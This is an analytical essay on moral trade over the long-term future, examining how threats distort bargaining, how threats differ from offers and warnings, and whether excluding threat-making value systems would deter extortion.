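# Excluding value systems that make threats from moral trade over the long-term future

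## Moral trade over the future and the problem of threats

Moral trade is an exchange between people with different moral views that each side accepts because it makes the world better by that side's own standards. The philosopher Toby Ord introduced the idea in *Moral Trade* (2015) with a story about two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because of the suffering the meat industry causes. Paul thinks that animals do not matter morally, but he gives a tenth of his income to charities that help people in poor countries. Each sees that the other is willing to make sacrifices and wishes some of them were for the right cause. Without either persuading the other, they agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. By giving up a small convenience, Paul gets several hundred dollars more a year to the poor. Victoria roughly doubles her impact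 on animal suffering in return for a modest donation.

People with directly opposed moral views can also trade. Ord imagines two coworkers who are about to donate $1,000 each to opposite sides of a fight over gun control. Both would rather see $2,000 go to Oxfam than have their donations cancel out, so they give the money to Oxfam instead. Ord formally defines moral trade as any trade that differences in moral views make possible, including trades in which one party only receives money. He uses "pure moral trade" only for trades that both sides consider a moral improvement, which matter most in debates about the long-term future.

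In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider whether people with different values could still reach a very good future. In one example, most of society has fairly ordinary moral views, while a smaller group consists of total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority turns the Milky Way into a familiar kind of utopia, and the utilitarians take all the other galaxies within reach. Both groups then get nearly the best future they could have hoped for, and this might happen even if one group were much smaller than the other.

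The division works because the two groups want different things from the cosmos. Groups might also differ in how soon they want resources or in how much risk they will accept. Sometimes they need not divide anything. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could build one society whose members have plenty of both. The gains from trade shrink when every group wants as many resources as possible and has its own very specific best use for them. Even so, Moorhouse and MacAskill think that partial moral agreement combined with trade is the most likely route to a future with most of the value it could have had, if only a narrow range of possible futures would have that much value.

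### How bargaining sets the shares

Such a deal gives each value system a share, which can be a set of resources, like the galaxies in the example, or weight in a goal that everyone pursues jointly. The size of the share depends largely on the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. Ord calls this the default and points out that nobody trading freely will accept a deal they consider worse than the default.

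Tomasik (2013) gives a numerical example in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to remove most of that suffering, even if much of the habitat is lost. Total victory is worth 100 to the winner and 0 to the loser. If each side has an even chance of winning an all-out contest, each can expect 50 from fighting, so the disagreement point is (50, 50). But the ecologists care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of termites. A compromise that removed 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, might be worth about 60 to each side.

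Now give the ecologists an 80 percent chance of winning. The disagreement point moves to 20 for the welfarists and 80 for the ecologists. Many deals beat that for both sides, so bargaining theorists need a rule for choosing among them. The best-known rule, from the mathematician John Nash, selects the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. Write *u* for the welfarists' payoff and *v* for the ecologists'. The rule then maximises

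(*u* − 20) × (*v* − 80).

Tomasik assumes for illustration that the best available deals lie on the curve *v* = 100 − *u*²/100. The product of the two sides' gains peaks at roughly *u* = 34 and *v* = 88, where the welfarists gain 14 and the ecologists gain 8. The ecologists still finish far ahead because of their large initial lead. Tomasik does not claim that this is fair. He writes that such bargains reflect each side's power and that this seems unavoidable. The bargains are appealing because each side can still get more than its "fractional share of power", in the words of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation*.

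If shares depend on the disagreement point, a party can improve its share by changing what happens when talks fail. Suppose we add to Tomasik's example that the weaker side can commit to an act that, if there is no deal, would cut the stronger side's payoff from 80 to 60 and the weaker side's from 20 to 15. The disagreement point is now (15, 60), and Nash's rule gives about 42 to the weaker side and 82 to the stronger. The weaker side gains 8 and the stronger side loses 6 compared with the deal without the threat, though nobody has carried out the act or produced anything that anyone wanted.

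Nash studied this possibility in 1953. He treated the choice of what to do if talks fail as a separate game, in which each player picks the action that most improves its bargaining position. Theorists call the outcome of this game the threat point. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) reviews this work and shows that bargaining from the threat point can lead to outcomes worse than a Nash equilibrium, in which each player does the best it can given what the others are doing. So a bargain that improves on the threat point may still be worse than a situation without threats.

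Tomasik thinks the reachable universe would be easiest to divide before anyone sends out self-replicating probes. Moorhouse and MacAskill also mostly have in mind bargaining before widespread settlement, when the parties would be trading claims to resources that no one has reached yet. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib 2026), which defends markets and democracy as the way to govern the far future, argues however that first holdings need not determine final ones. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. This is a fair reply to the worry that whoever grabs a galaxy first keeps it forever, though it helps less against extortion. Later trade moves a resource to whoever will pay the most for it, but it does not return what a victim has already handed over, and a party that can threaten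 at the opening bargain can presumably threaten at the next one.

### What threats do to the bargain

In Moorhouse and MacAskill's account of threats, Alice and Bob want different things, and Alice credibly commits to making the world worse on Bob's view unless he makes concessions. If Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not, she can extract resources from him by threatening to mistreat animals, and spend the resources on things he does not value at all. Bob loses the resources if he gives in, and animals are mistreated if he refuses and Alice carries out the threat. Either way, he will probably regard the world as worse than if Alice had never existed, whereas a party who turns down an ordinary offer is no worse off than before.

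Ord had noticed a milder version of this problem. A person who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might start just so that a vegetarian will offer him something to stop. Ord was not very worried, because people who came to believe that such offers made things worse overall would stop making them. This reply is weaker against Alice, because if she has already bound herself to act when Bob refuses her demand, his refusal triggers the harm.

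Such commitments may become easier to make. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to enable iron-clad contracts, which would remove lack of trust as one of the main obstacles to moral trade. But these contracts may also bind people to carry out threats. MacAskill's summary of the essay, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, describes groups that modify themselves, or enter binding commitments, so that they will produce what others regard as bad unless those others hand over resources.

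Alice could instead threaten to destroy something Bob values, or to withhold something good that she could easily provide. Moorhouse and MacAskill find these threats less concerning, because threatening to cause a specific harm generally gives the threatener more leverage for the same sacrifice.

The worst outcomes of this kind would involve suffering on an astronomical scale, and the risks of such outcomes are called suffering risks, or s-risks. In *Better Futures*, the series to which the essay belongs, MacAskill (2025) classes s-risks with the factors that determine how well the future goes if humanity survives, rather than whether it survives. An s-risk need not involve a threat, but someone who wanted leverage over people who abhor suffering would have a reason to threaten to cause it, and with the resources of whole galaxies they could threaten a very large amount.

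The damage from carried-out threats would depend on how heavily bads weigh against goods. In a note to their essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that 1 percent of all resources goes into executing threats of the worst kind. If bads and goods count equally, the future loses 2 percentage points of its value, one for the good those resources would have produced and one for the bad they produce instead. If bads weigh 100 times as much as goods, the future contains 99 units of good and 100 of bad, so it is worse than nothing.

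This result depends heavily on the weight of 100. If bads weigh *w* times as much as goods, executed threats cancel all the value of the future once they absorb a fraction 1/(1 + *w*) of resources. MacAskill's own estimate, taken from draft work, is that bads like suffering deserve around 4 to 10 times the weight of goods like happiness. At those weights, threats would have to absorb between 20 and 9 percent of resources to bring the total to zero, and a 1 percent loss to threats would lower the total by 5 to 11 points, which is serious but not ruinous. However, some bads may take far fewer resources to create than any good that would make up for them. In this arithmetic, that has the same effect as a higher weight, so it could also lead to the grim result.

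Moorhouse and MacAskill ask which of several families of moral views still permit a mostly great future if executed threats take up a small but meaningful fraction of resources. They find that such a future stays likely only on views where value has an upper limit, goods and bads offset each other in a single sum, and bads do not weigh very heavily. If society could prevent the threats, trade and compromise would fall short of a mostly great future only on views where value keeps rising in proportion to resources. They conclude that people should try hard to prevent such threats "even if doing so is itself costly".

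Threats can also do harm without being carried out. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people who hold the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples. (MacAskill adds that readers who doubt there is a correct moral view can substitute the preferences they would have after ideal reflection.) Bargaining would then shift resources towards whoever was most willing to make threats.

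Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a legal system that reliably prevented these threats would be stable and agreeable to all sides. Existing law restricts extortion, blackmail and contracts signed under duress, but it sets a high threshold for intervening. Bob may lawfully tell Alice that he will be sad unless she gives him money, even if his sadness distresses her. No legal system has yet drawn the line so as to rule out value-destroying threats, which Moorhouse and MacAskill take as a sign that an objective line may be very hard to draw. This is weak evidence, since legislators have had little reason to try.

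None of this is settled. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that they have "not particularly dug into this issue, despite its importance", and they describe public writing on threats as very limited. One reason is that researchers hesitate to publish, because learning about the subject can sometimes make threats more likely. A little more has appeared since. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) deals with threats against AI agents built on language models. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that threats will target that goal instead of what the agent's owner cares about.

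Some writers extend the idea of trade to agents who cannot interact. In acausal trade, such agents cooperate by acting on predictions of each other's decisions, or on correlations between them. An agent might produce something that a distant stranger values, expecting strangers who reason the same way to do the same in return. One version of this is called superrational cooperation. Because the agents never negotiate, it is unclear what would count as the disagreement point. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* leaves this as an open problem and allows that threats might matter even in acausal trade.

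### The proposal to exclude threat-makers

One response to threats is for the parties who divide or jointly shape the future to give no share to threat-making value systems, meaning those whose holders would create disvalue for others as leverage whenever it was to their advantage. (Disvalue is whatever a given value system counts as bad.) The reasoning is that extortion stops being worthwhile if a readiness to extort excludes a value system from the bargain. No single author appears to have published this argument in full, so the version below combines ideas from bargaining theory, decision theory, ethics and the literature on s-risks. Moorhouse and MacAskill provide much of the motivation, but they do not propose exclusion.

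Excluding a party that makes threats goes further than refusing to give in to them, because it also means giving up trades on other matters that would have benefited both sides. Exclusion does not remove the excluded party's power either. In Tomasik's second example, the weaker side can expect 20 from fighting, so it has no reason to accept a settlement that offers it nothing.

Whether exclusion would deter anyone depends on what potential threat-makers expect and whether they would respond to it. A separate question is whether the parties can justify exclusion without morally judging the values they exclude. Tomasik's case for compromise does not require such a judgment. He thinks people should be ready to bargain even with factions whose goals worry them. A rule that excluded value systems for their content would abandon that attitude, but a rule that excluded parties for threats they have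 actually made might keep it, since people with admirable values would lose their share for the same act. Neither rule neatly fits threat-making value systems, because they are defined by what their holders would do, and the holders may not have done it yet.

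## What counts as a threat, and as a threat-making value system

A rule against threat-makers needs some way to tell threats from offers, warnings, hard bargaining and retaliation. This is difficult partly because the payments can look the same. In *Blackmailing for Mutual Good* (1993), the political scientist Russell Hardin explains that "blackmail" once meant the tribute, often cattle or labour, that people on the English side of the border paid to Scottish chieftains for immunity from raids. A farmer might hand over the same cow whether the chieftain was selling protection from other marauders or extorting payment for protection from his own raids.

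Tobias Baumann, who writes about s-risks, gives an example in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has, but pressing it would cost her $500. She threatens to press it unless he pays her $1,000. If she presses it, she ends up with $9,500 and he has nothing. If he pays, she has $11,000 and he has $9,000. Both do better if he pays than if she presses the button, Alice by $1,500 and Bob by $9,000, just as both sides gain from a sale. This is why Baumann says extortion and bargaining have the same payoff structure. But compared with what they had at the start, Alice has gained $1,000 and Bob has lost $1,000.

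Whether an act counts as a threat therefore depends on the baseline used to judge if it makes someone better or worse off. Baumann uses a "default option", which he admits is vague. He suggests that it might be whatever a party would have done if it had simply pursued its own goals. In positive-sum trade, both sides change their behaviour and do better than under the default. In extortion, one side threatens to leave the other worse off than under the default unless it gets resources such as money or time. Carrying out the threat usually harms the threatener too, or at least doesn't benefit it. Retaliation also harms both sides, but it responds to a harmful or uncooperative act.

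Suppose Bob also has a button, which would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he commits to pressing it whenever she presses hers, he has conditionally committed to hurting her, just as she has to hurting him. But Alice can avoid the harm by leaving Bob alone, which leaves her no worse off than the baseline. If refusing to pay counted as "uncooperative" in Baumann's definition, Alice could call pressing her own button retaliation. To keep retaliation distinct from extortion, the act that provokes it should leave someone worse off than the baseline.

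Philosophers, lawyers and decision theorists have proposed several tests for what counts as a threat, and three cases help to compare them. A mugger says he will shoot a passer-by unless she hands over her wallet. A seller says he will refuse to sell a bicycle unless the customer pays $120. A state says it will imprison anyone who commits burglary.

### Payoffs and the default outcome

One test for extortion, from writing on decision theory, compares three outcomes: nobody makes a demand (the default), the target gives in (surrender), or the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat (execution). The demand is extortion if the threatener likes surrender best, the target likes the default best, and both like execution least.

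The mugger's demand clearly counts as a threat. By default, the passer-by walks home with her wallet. She prefers that to losing the wallet, and greatly prefers it to being shot. The mugger wants the wallet, but shooting her would gain him nothing and might send him to prison.

Suppose the bicycle is worth $60 to the seller and $150 to the customer, and he asks for $120. If the default is no sale, the customer gains $30 by paying, so she has no complaint. If she refuses and he walks away, they are back at the default. But suppose the seller would have accepted $100 if he had not noticed how much she wanted the bicycle. If we treat a sale at $100 as the default, the seller gains $40 under the default, $60 if she pays $120, and nothing if he walks away. The customer gains $50, $30 and nothing in the same three cases. The seller and customer now rank these outcomes as the mugger and the passer-by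 do, so the same haggling counts as extortion.

Whether the state commits extortion by threatening burglars with prison depends just as heavily on the default. If the default is that burglars keep what they steal, a burglar prefers the default to giving up burglary, and prefers giving up burglary to prison. The state most wants people to give up burglary, and least wants to both suffer the burglary and pay for the prison. On this default, criminal law is extortion. If the default is that people leave each other's houses alone, criminal law is not extortion, because a would-be burglar who complies loses nothing compared with the default.

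The payoff test shows what follows from a default but does not help anyone choose one, and the parties in real disputes often disagree about the default. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took it as the default that Cuba had no nuclear missiles. The Soviets could reply that countries were free to station missiles with their allies, as the United States had done in Turkey. Each side could then see the other as the one making threats.

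### Being known to pay

Another test, which doesn't require naming a default, comes from a comment on *Implicit extortion*, a post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. You are dealing with extortion if you are worse off when other people expect you to pay, and with trade if you are better off. The commenter offers this as a possible definition and says there may be better ones.

According to Baumann, the difference arises because giving in to extortion encourages others to try it, whereas completing a good bargain attracts more people who want to trade. Muggers have little reason to target someone known never to hand over her wallet, unless they would shoot her anyway. Someone known never to buy bicycles, however, may miss a good deal because sellers won't contact her.

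Hard bargaining complicates this, because the customer benefits if sellers expect her to buy a bicycle at a reasonable price but suffers if they expect her to pay anything up to $150. So we need to specify what others expect of her. The seller counts as a trader if they expect only that she is open to trade, but he looks a little like an extorter if they expect her to accept any terms.

State punishment is even harder to classify. States imprison people to protect others as well as to deter crime, so a burglar would probably gain nothing from a reputation for being undeterrable. He might escape punishment if deterrence were its only purpose. Baumann suggests judging the practice as a whole by comparing it with a world without it. Laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency technically fit his definition of extortion, if a pure egoist would by default not help. But the average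 person benefits from these laws and has reason to support them, which may explain why people accept them. A practice can still work by threats even if it benefits the average person.

Another commenter objected that in all of these cases, people pay only when they expect to be better off than if they had refused. One might equally treat rain as a threat to anyone without an umbrella. The reply was that rain falls whether or not people respond, while people make threats because they expect the target to respond. This seems right, and it explains why expecting the target to pay can bring about the harm.

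A threat can be made without words. In what Christiano calls implicit extortion, a manipulator harms the target whenever it doesn't do what the manipulator wants, until the target learns to comply. Suppose the target is a learning algorithm that occasionally experiments. The manipulator asks it for $100 ten times, and it refuses once. The manipulator responds by spending $500 to cause $150 of damage, but still collects $900 from the other nine requests and makes a profit of $400. The target may never realise that anyone is extorting it. A definition of threats should therefore include consistent patterns of punishment, even unannounced ones.

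### Contrived threats and uncontrived warnings

The law has a similar problem with threats to do things that are themselves legal. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, proposes a factual test. A threat is contrived if the speaker would not have carried out the threatened act had they been unable to threaten it. If they would have done it anyway, telling the other party about it is an uncontrived warning. The speaker's wording and purpose make no difference, except as evidence of what the speaker would have done.

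One of his examples is a court case about a couple who had agreed to buy a house in a new development and then decided to divorce. They told the developer that unless he cancelled the contract and returned their deposit, they would buy the house and deliberately resell it to someone undesirable, which would lower the value of his neighbouring land. The law allowed them to sell to anyone. But the threat was contrived, because selling only to undesirable buyers would probably have lowered their own price, and their only reason to do it was to put pressure on the developer. If such a buyer had offered them 10 percent above the market price, they would have sold to him anyway, and telling the developer would have been a warning. The developer would have been glad to hear it, because he could then have made them a better offer.

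Elhauge supports the test with a general argument about changes to contracts. The threatener's payoffs are *d* from the existing contract, *s* from the changed contract and *x* from the threatened act, and the other party's are *d*′, *s*′ and *x*′. The other party prefers the existing contract but would accept the change to avoid the threatened act, so *d*′ > *s*′ > *x*′. The threatener likes the change best. The argument depends on how the threatener ranks the existing contract against the threatened act.

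If *s* > *x* > *d*, the threatener would rather carry out the act than keep to the contract, so this is a warning. If the law prevents the parties from changing the contract in response to the warning, the threatener carries out the act, and both sides are worse off than they would have been with the change.

If *s* > *d* > *x*, the threat is contrived. Prevent it, and both parties keep to the contract. The threatener loses a chance to gain *s* − *d*, but Elhauge argues that even potential threateners would want such threats prevented in advance. If the change benefits the threatener more than it harms the other party, the threatener can get it by offering a bonus *b*, where

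*s* − *d* > *b* > *d*′ − *s*′.

Both sides then do better than under the original contract. If the change does more harm than good, people who foresee such threats will ask for better terms at the start and rely less on their contracts, which hurts everyone. A failed threat is no better, since it leads to either the harmful act or pointless conflict.

The payoff test also requires a threatener to have the ranking *s* > *d* > *x*. Elhauge adds a way to determine the default, which is to ask what would have happened if threats had been impossible. His argument for banning contrived threats assumes that a contract already exists, and groups bargaining for the first time over distant galaxies may not have one. But we can still ask what each group would do if it could not make threats.

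The mugger's threat is contrived because he would have no reason to shoot someone he could not threaten. Elhauge uses a similar case, in which someone is forced at gunpoint to change a contract, to show that contrived threats can work even when the threatener will probably not carry them out, since a 1 percent chance of death is enough to make most people sign. The bicycle seller who refuses to take less than $120 is giving a warning if he would rather keep the bicycle than accept less, but his refusal is contrived if he would have sold it for $100. Elhauge's test, taken alone, would therefore count a good deal of ordinary haggling as threats.

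Whether a state's threat to punish is contrived depends on why it punishes. A state that imprisoned burglars only to deter others would have no reason to do so if it could not make its policy known, so its threat would be contrived. A state that also wanted to keep burglars off the streets would imprison some of them anyway. Elhauge does not need to settle which kind of threat the state makes, because he allows it to make either kind where it has the power to compel people directly.

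### What normally happens and what ought to happen

Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) shaped most later philosophical work on threats. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version, P coerces Q when P wants to stop Q from doing something and tells Q that doing it will bring a consequence that makes it less attractive than not doing it. Q must find this claim credible and give up the action, partly to avoid the consequence. A refused threat is therefore at most attempted coercion. This definition is too narrow for bargaining over the future, where a refused threat may lead to disaster.

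Nozick separates threats from offers by comparing the proposal with the "normal or natural or expected course of events". The encyclopedia explains this test by splitting each proposal into two conditional statements and looking at the one whose outcome the recipient likes less. For the mugger, that statement is that he will harm the passer-by if she keeps her wallet. People who keep their wallets normally come to no harm, so he is making a threat. For the bicycle seller, it is that a customer who does not pay gets no bicycle. This is what normally happens to people who do not pay, so he is making an offer.

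But "expected" can mean either what people predict will happen or what morality requires. In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning for no particular reason says he will not beat him tomorrow if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should beat the slave at all. When the predicted and morally required courses of events differ, Nozick uses whichever one the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten, so the owner has threatened him.

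Other philosophers give one consideration priority in every case. For Michael Gorr, it is the recipient's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that customers might prefer free electricity, so by this standard a company that cuts off people who do not pay their bills would be threatening them. Alan Wertheimer instead compares the proposal with how well off the recipient ought to be, which often depends on the recipient's rights. On this view, the bicycle seller makes no threat however hard he bargains, because the customer has no right to his bicycle.

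Even the seller's offer may be coercive, depending on what the seller did earlier. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports David Zimmerman's view that an offer can be coercive if the person making it has stopped the recipient from getting something better. Zimmerman's example is someone who offers a badly paid job while preventing the worker from looking elsewhere. A seller who first kept every other bicycle dealer out of town would be in a similar position. Merely raising the price is different. According to the teaching handout *Coercion* (2026), Harry Frankfurt objected to Nozick that a merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than before, yet only makes them a less attractive offer.

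In a country whose courts reliably and justly imprison burglars, prison is both what a burglar can expect and what morality permits, so the state makes no threat if either of these is the baseline. The state does make a threat if the baseline is life without the penalty. Kiener describes the same disagreement about a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot". Theorists who define coercion partly in moral terms say that a robber coerces but the officer does not, while those who leave morality out of the definition say that both coerce.

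Elhauge thinks that adding morality to the baseline backfires. If someone is going to do something immoral anyway, forbidding them from bargaining about it only ensures that they do it. If a law only stopped the slave owner from offering his deal, the slave would still be beaten. Elhauge would instead raise the penalty for the immoral act. This objection has force where someone can impose such a penalty, and it shows that a moral baseline condemns some proposals that would make the recipient better off. A further question is whether a factual baseline can avoid moral judgement.

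### From threats to value systems

All of these tests classify acts or proposals. Baumann, Elhauge and Nozick do not say what would make a whole value system threat-making, so the definition given earlier goes beyond their accounts. It counts a value system as threat-making if its holders would create disvalue for others as leverage when doing so is to their advantage. It therefore depends on what people would do, including in situations they have never faced.

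Whether the holders of a value system make threats depends on what they want, what methods they are willing to use, and whether threats would work. Baumann lists three conditions that make extortion more feasible: the threatener has much to gain and little to lose, the target has little to gain by resisting compared with what it could lose, and the threat would hurt the target far more than the threatener. In the example of Alice and her button, Alice could gain $1,000 or lose $500, a ratio of 2. By resisting, Bob could save $1,000 or lose $9,000 more than if he had paid. The button destroys $20 of his money for every dollar it costs her.

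If Bob is certain to press his own button in reply, pressing hers now costs Alice $2,500 in total and costs Bob $11,000. Her ratio of possible gain to loss falls from 2 to 0.4, and the damage to Bob per dollar she loses falls from $20 to $4.40. Alice may well decide to leave him alone, but her goals have not changed. She would still create disvalue for Bob when doing so benefited her, so her values remain threat-making by this definition even if she never threatens anyone.

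Someone else might leave Bob alone because they think it wrong to use another person's losses as leverage. This is a constraint on means, and we should count it as part of a value system. Two groups that want the same future then have different value systems if only one accepts the constraint. "When that pays" must mean that a threat would advance the holders' other goals, leaving aside any objection to threats. Otherwise we could say that people with strong scruples never meet this condition, and we couldn't distinguish having scruples from lacking an opportunity.

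Most goals give their holders some reason to make threats. People who want to build as many gardens as possible, for example, could build more with their neighbours' resources. But goals can also discourage threats. Someone who cares about animals loses by their own standards if they have to carry out a threat to mistreat them. Baumann notes that potential extorters may hold back for this reason when their values overlap with the target's. People who need only a few resources to get everything they want also have little to gain from extortion. Only a constraint or an unfavourable situation would stop someone who always wants more and does not care about what the target wants to protect.

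The phrase "create disvalue" narrows the definition. The bicycle seller who pretends he would not accept $100 may be making a contrived threat to withhold something good, but he does not threaten to produce anything the customer considers bad. Groups that only bargain hard over galaxies are therefore not threat-making value systems. Without this restriction, very few parties would be left to trade with.

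### Abhorrent goals without threats

Goals that most people find abhorrent are neither necessary nor sufficient for making threats. In a hypothetical example, several groups each control 100 galaxies and live next to people who abhor suffering. Some are gardeners, who would use all 100 galaxies for gardens if nobody could make or respond to threats. Others are sadists, who value suffering for its own sake but also like monuments. Left to themselves, the sadists would use 5 galaxies for suffering and 95 for monuments.

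| | Threatens | Does not threaten |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary goals** | Gardeners commit to using 2 galaxies for suffering unless the neighbours give them 10. They do not want the suffering, and carrying out the threat would cost them 2 galaxies of gardens. | Gardeners could extract the same 10 galaxies but think it wrong to use suffering as leverage. They offer the neighbours useful technology in exchange for territory. |
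| **Abhorrent goals** | Sadists commit to using 20 galaxies for suffering unless the neighbours give them 10. This is 15 more than they would choose for themselves. | Sadists use 5 galaxies for suffering, as they always intended, and demand nothing. |

The two groups of gardeners in the first row have the same goals, and if the threatening gardeners always get their way, both groups will only ever produce gardens. But only one group has a threat-making value system. The sadists who demand nothing may produce more suffering than the threatening gardeners, since the neighbours might give in or the gardeners might back down. A rule against threat-making value systems would exclude the threatening gardeners and admit these sadists. Anyone who objects to admitting the sadists is objecting to what they value, which would call for a different rule.

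Now suppose that the sadists who demand nothing tell their neighbours that they will use 5 galaxies for suffering, but would build monuments there instead if the neighbours gave them 3 galaxies. On Elhauge's test, this is a warning followed by an offer, although it sounds very much like extortion. The suffering would have happened even if the sadists had been unable to say anything. The payoff test gives the same answer if the default is what the sadists would do on their own, because refusing then leaves the neighbours no worse off than the default. If the neighbours prefer losing 3 galaxies to seeing 5 filled with suffering, both sides gain from the deal.

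Under Nozick's rule, the same announcement is a threat. The sadists resemble the slave owner, who would also have gone on as before. What will happen differs from what ought to happen, and the neighbours prefer what ought to happen. The test of being known to pay gives a less clear result, because a reputation for paying helps the neighbours reach a deal with sincere sadists but may also attract groups that only claim to be sadists.

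There is good reason to use the factual baseline for a rule about threat-makers. In Ord's example, Paul gives up meat in return for a donation from Victoria, who thinks eating meat is wrong. If asking for something in exchange for giving up an act the other person considers wrong always counted as a threat, many moral trades would be extortion. Paul's side of the bargain is acceptable because he ate meat before anyone offered him anything to stop. Taking up meat-eating in order to receive such an offer would be contrived.

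A single announcement can contain both a warning and a threat. Elhauge says that accurately reporting a 50 percent chance of some act is a warning, while threatening to make the act certain is contrived, since it might not have happened without the threat. When the sadists in the table say they will use 20 galaxies for suffering, the first 5 are a warning and the other 15 are a threat. People with abhorrent goals can therefore make threats as well as warnings, and their threats may be easier to make because they mind carrying them out less.

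A group might also acquire the abhorrent goal on purpose. Suppose the gardeners alter their own minds so that they sincerely want to fill 5 galaxies with suffering, and then ask their neighbours to pay them not to. By the time they announce this, they would do it even if nobody were listening. Elhauge reports that Thomas Schelling, the economist and conflict theorist, defined a warning by what would be in the speaker's interest immediately before speaking. By that definition, the altered gardeners are giving a warning. Elhauge disagrees, and considers a threat contrived if people made it credible by taking steps they would not have taken without the ability to threaten. For the gardeners, the test is what they would have wanted if they had never expected anyone to pay.

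That may be hard to establish many generations later, when the descendants of the altered gardeners have never wanted anything else. Payments could also spread sadistic goals that nobody chose as leverage. If neighbours regularly pay sadists to restrain themselves, groups with sadistic goals may grow while similar groups without them shrink. The surviving sadists would be sincere, even though the payments had helped make their goals common.

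## The argument that exclusion deters extortion

If rewarding threateners encourages threats, penalizing them might discourage threats. Exclusion would penalize them by denying them the gains they could have made from trade. Baumann comes close to this idea in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, where he points out that threateners lose later trade with their targets and suggests that potential targets could form coalitions to punish threateners.

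A similar idea appears in older moral philosophy. Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, argued that people should not bargain from the threat point, because the starting position must rule out any advantage gained by making others worse off. He also thought it rational to be "narrowly compliant", which Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, explains as joining a cooperative scheme only if it gives you at least a fair share. This is closer to refusing to give in to a threat than to excluding whoever made it. Someone with this disposition would presumably turn down terms that a threat had distorted, but could still accept fair terms from the same person later.

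The argument for exclusion needs four premises:

1. People make threats because they expect to gain by them.
2. If they know that a threat will exclude them from trade, they expect to gain less.
3. The parties to the bargain can apply the policy to threat-makers without applying it to everyone else.
4. The policy costs those parties less than the threats it prevents would have cost them.

### When a threat pays

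In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann expresses his three conditions for feasible extortion as ratios. He applies them to an example in which Alice threatens to spend $500 to destroy Bob's $10,000 unless Bob pays her $1,000.

| Ratio | In the example | Extortion works well only if it is | A change that would prevent extortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r*₁: what Alice can gain, divided by what she can lose | 2 | above 1 | Pressing the button costs Alice $5,000, so *r*₁ = 0.2 |
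| *r*₂: what Bob loses by paying, divided by how much more he loses if she presses the button | 0.11 | below 1 | Alice demands $9,000, so *r*₂ = 9 |
| *t*: the harm to Bob, divided by the cost to Alice | 20 | above 1 | The button also destroys all of Alice's money, so *t* = 1 |

Baumann thinks all three ratios must favour the threatener for a threat to make sense. During the Cold War, each superpower could have done the other enormous damage at little direct cost, but neither could sensibly have demanded money by threatening to drop a nuclear bomb, because retaliation would have harmed the threatener far more than the payment would have helped it.

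Bob's counterthreat works in the same way. Even when Bob has his button, *t* is 4.4, well above Baumann's cut-off. Alice's threat is unattractive because *r*₁ falls to 0.4.

The cut-offs are rules of thumb that Baumann does not derive, but they fit the premise that people make threats when they expect to gain. There are exceptions, since some people gain from carrying out a threat even if the target never gives in. Members of the mafia may win respect this way, and school bullies may gain status. Baumann expects that a reputation for making threats usually hurts the threatener, but he considers this far from clear.

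Other people may carry out threats because they have made themselves the sort of person who does. Derek Parfit (2001) argued that we could benefit from being disposed to fulfil our own threats and ignore other people's, but he denied that this benefit would make it rational to act on the disposition. People who already have the disposition may act on it anyway, so exclusion would have to influence their earlier decision about whether to acquire it.

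### Adding exclusion to the example

Baumann's example does not include exclusion. Adding it requires only one more number, but Baumann does not himself draw the resulting conclusions.

Let *D* be the $1,000 that Alice demands, *c* the $500 it costs her to press the button, *p* the chance that Bob pays, and *G* the gains from trade that she forfeits through exclusion. Assume that she always carries out a threat if Bob refuses, and that exclusion follows any threat, whether or not he pays. On average, making the threat then changes Alice's wealth by

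*p* × *D* − (1 − *p*) × *c* − *G*.

She gains only if

*p* > (*c* + *G*) / (*D* + *c*).

Without exclusion, *G* is zero, and the threat pays if the chance that Bob gives in is above one third. If exclusion would cost Alice $400, the chance must be above three fifths. If it would cost her $1,000 or more, the threat never pays, because even a certain payment would at best make up for the trade she lost. This last result does not depend on what it costs her to press the button.

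In this model, requiring Baumann's first ratio, *r*₁, to be above 1 means that Alice must be able to profit on average even if Bob is as likely to refuse as to pay. Exclusion that costs her $250 lowers the ratio to exactly 1, because she would then gain $750 if he pays and lose $750 if he refuses.

Now suppose that Bob is certain to refuse and Alice knows it. Threatening him would cost her $500 and gain her nothing, even if he were happy to trade with her the next day. So if refusal is certain and carrying out the threat would make the threatener even slightly worse off, exclusion adds no deterrence. This is a problem for the proposal, because exclusion would stop Bob from trading with Alice, which he could still do if he only refused to pay.

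The case for exclusion therefore depends on targets who might give in, and these aren't hard to imagine. If Alice is serious, Bob loses ten times as much by refusing as by giving in. Someone who thinks suffering matters far more than happiness might find it very hard to refuse a threat to create suffering on an astronomical scale.

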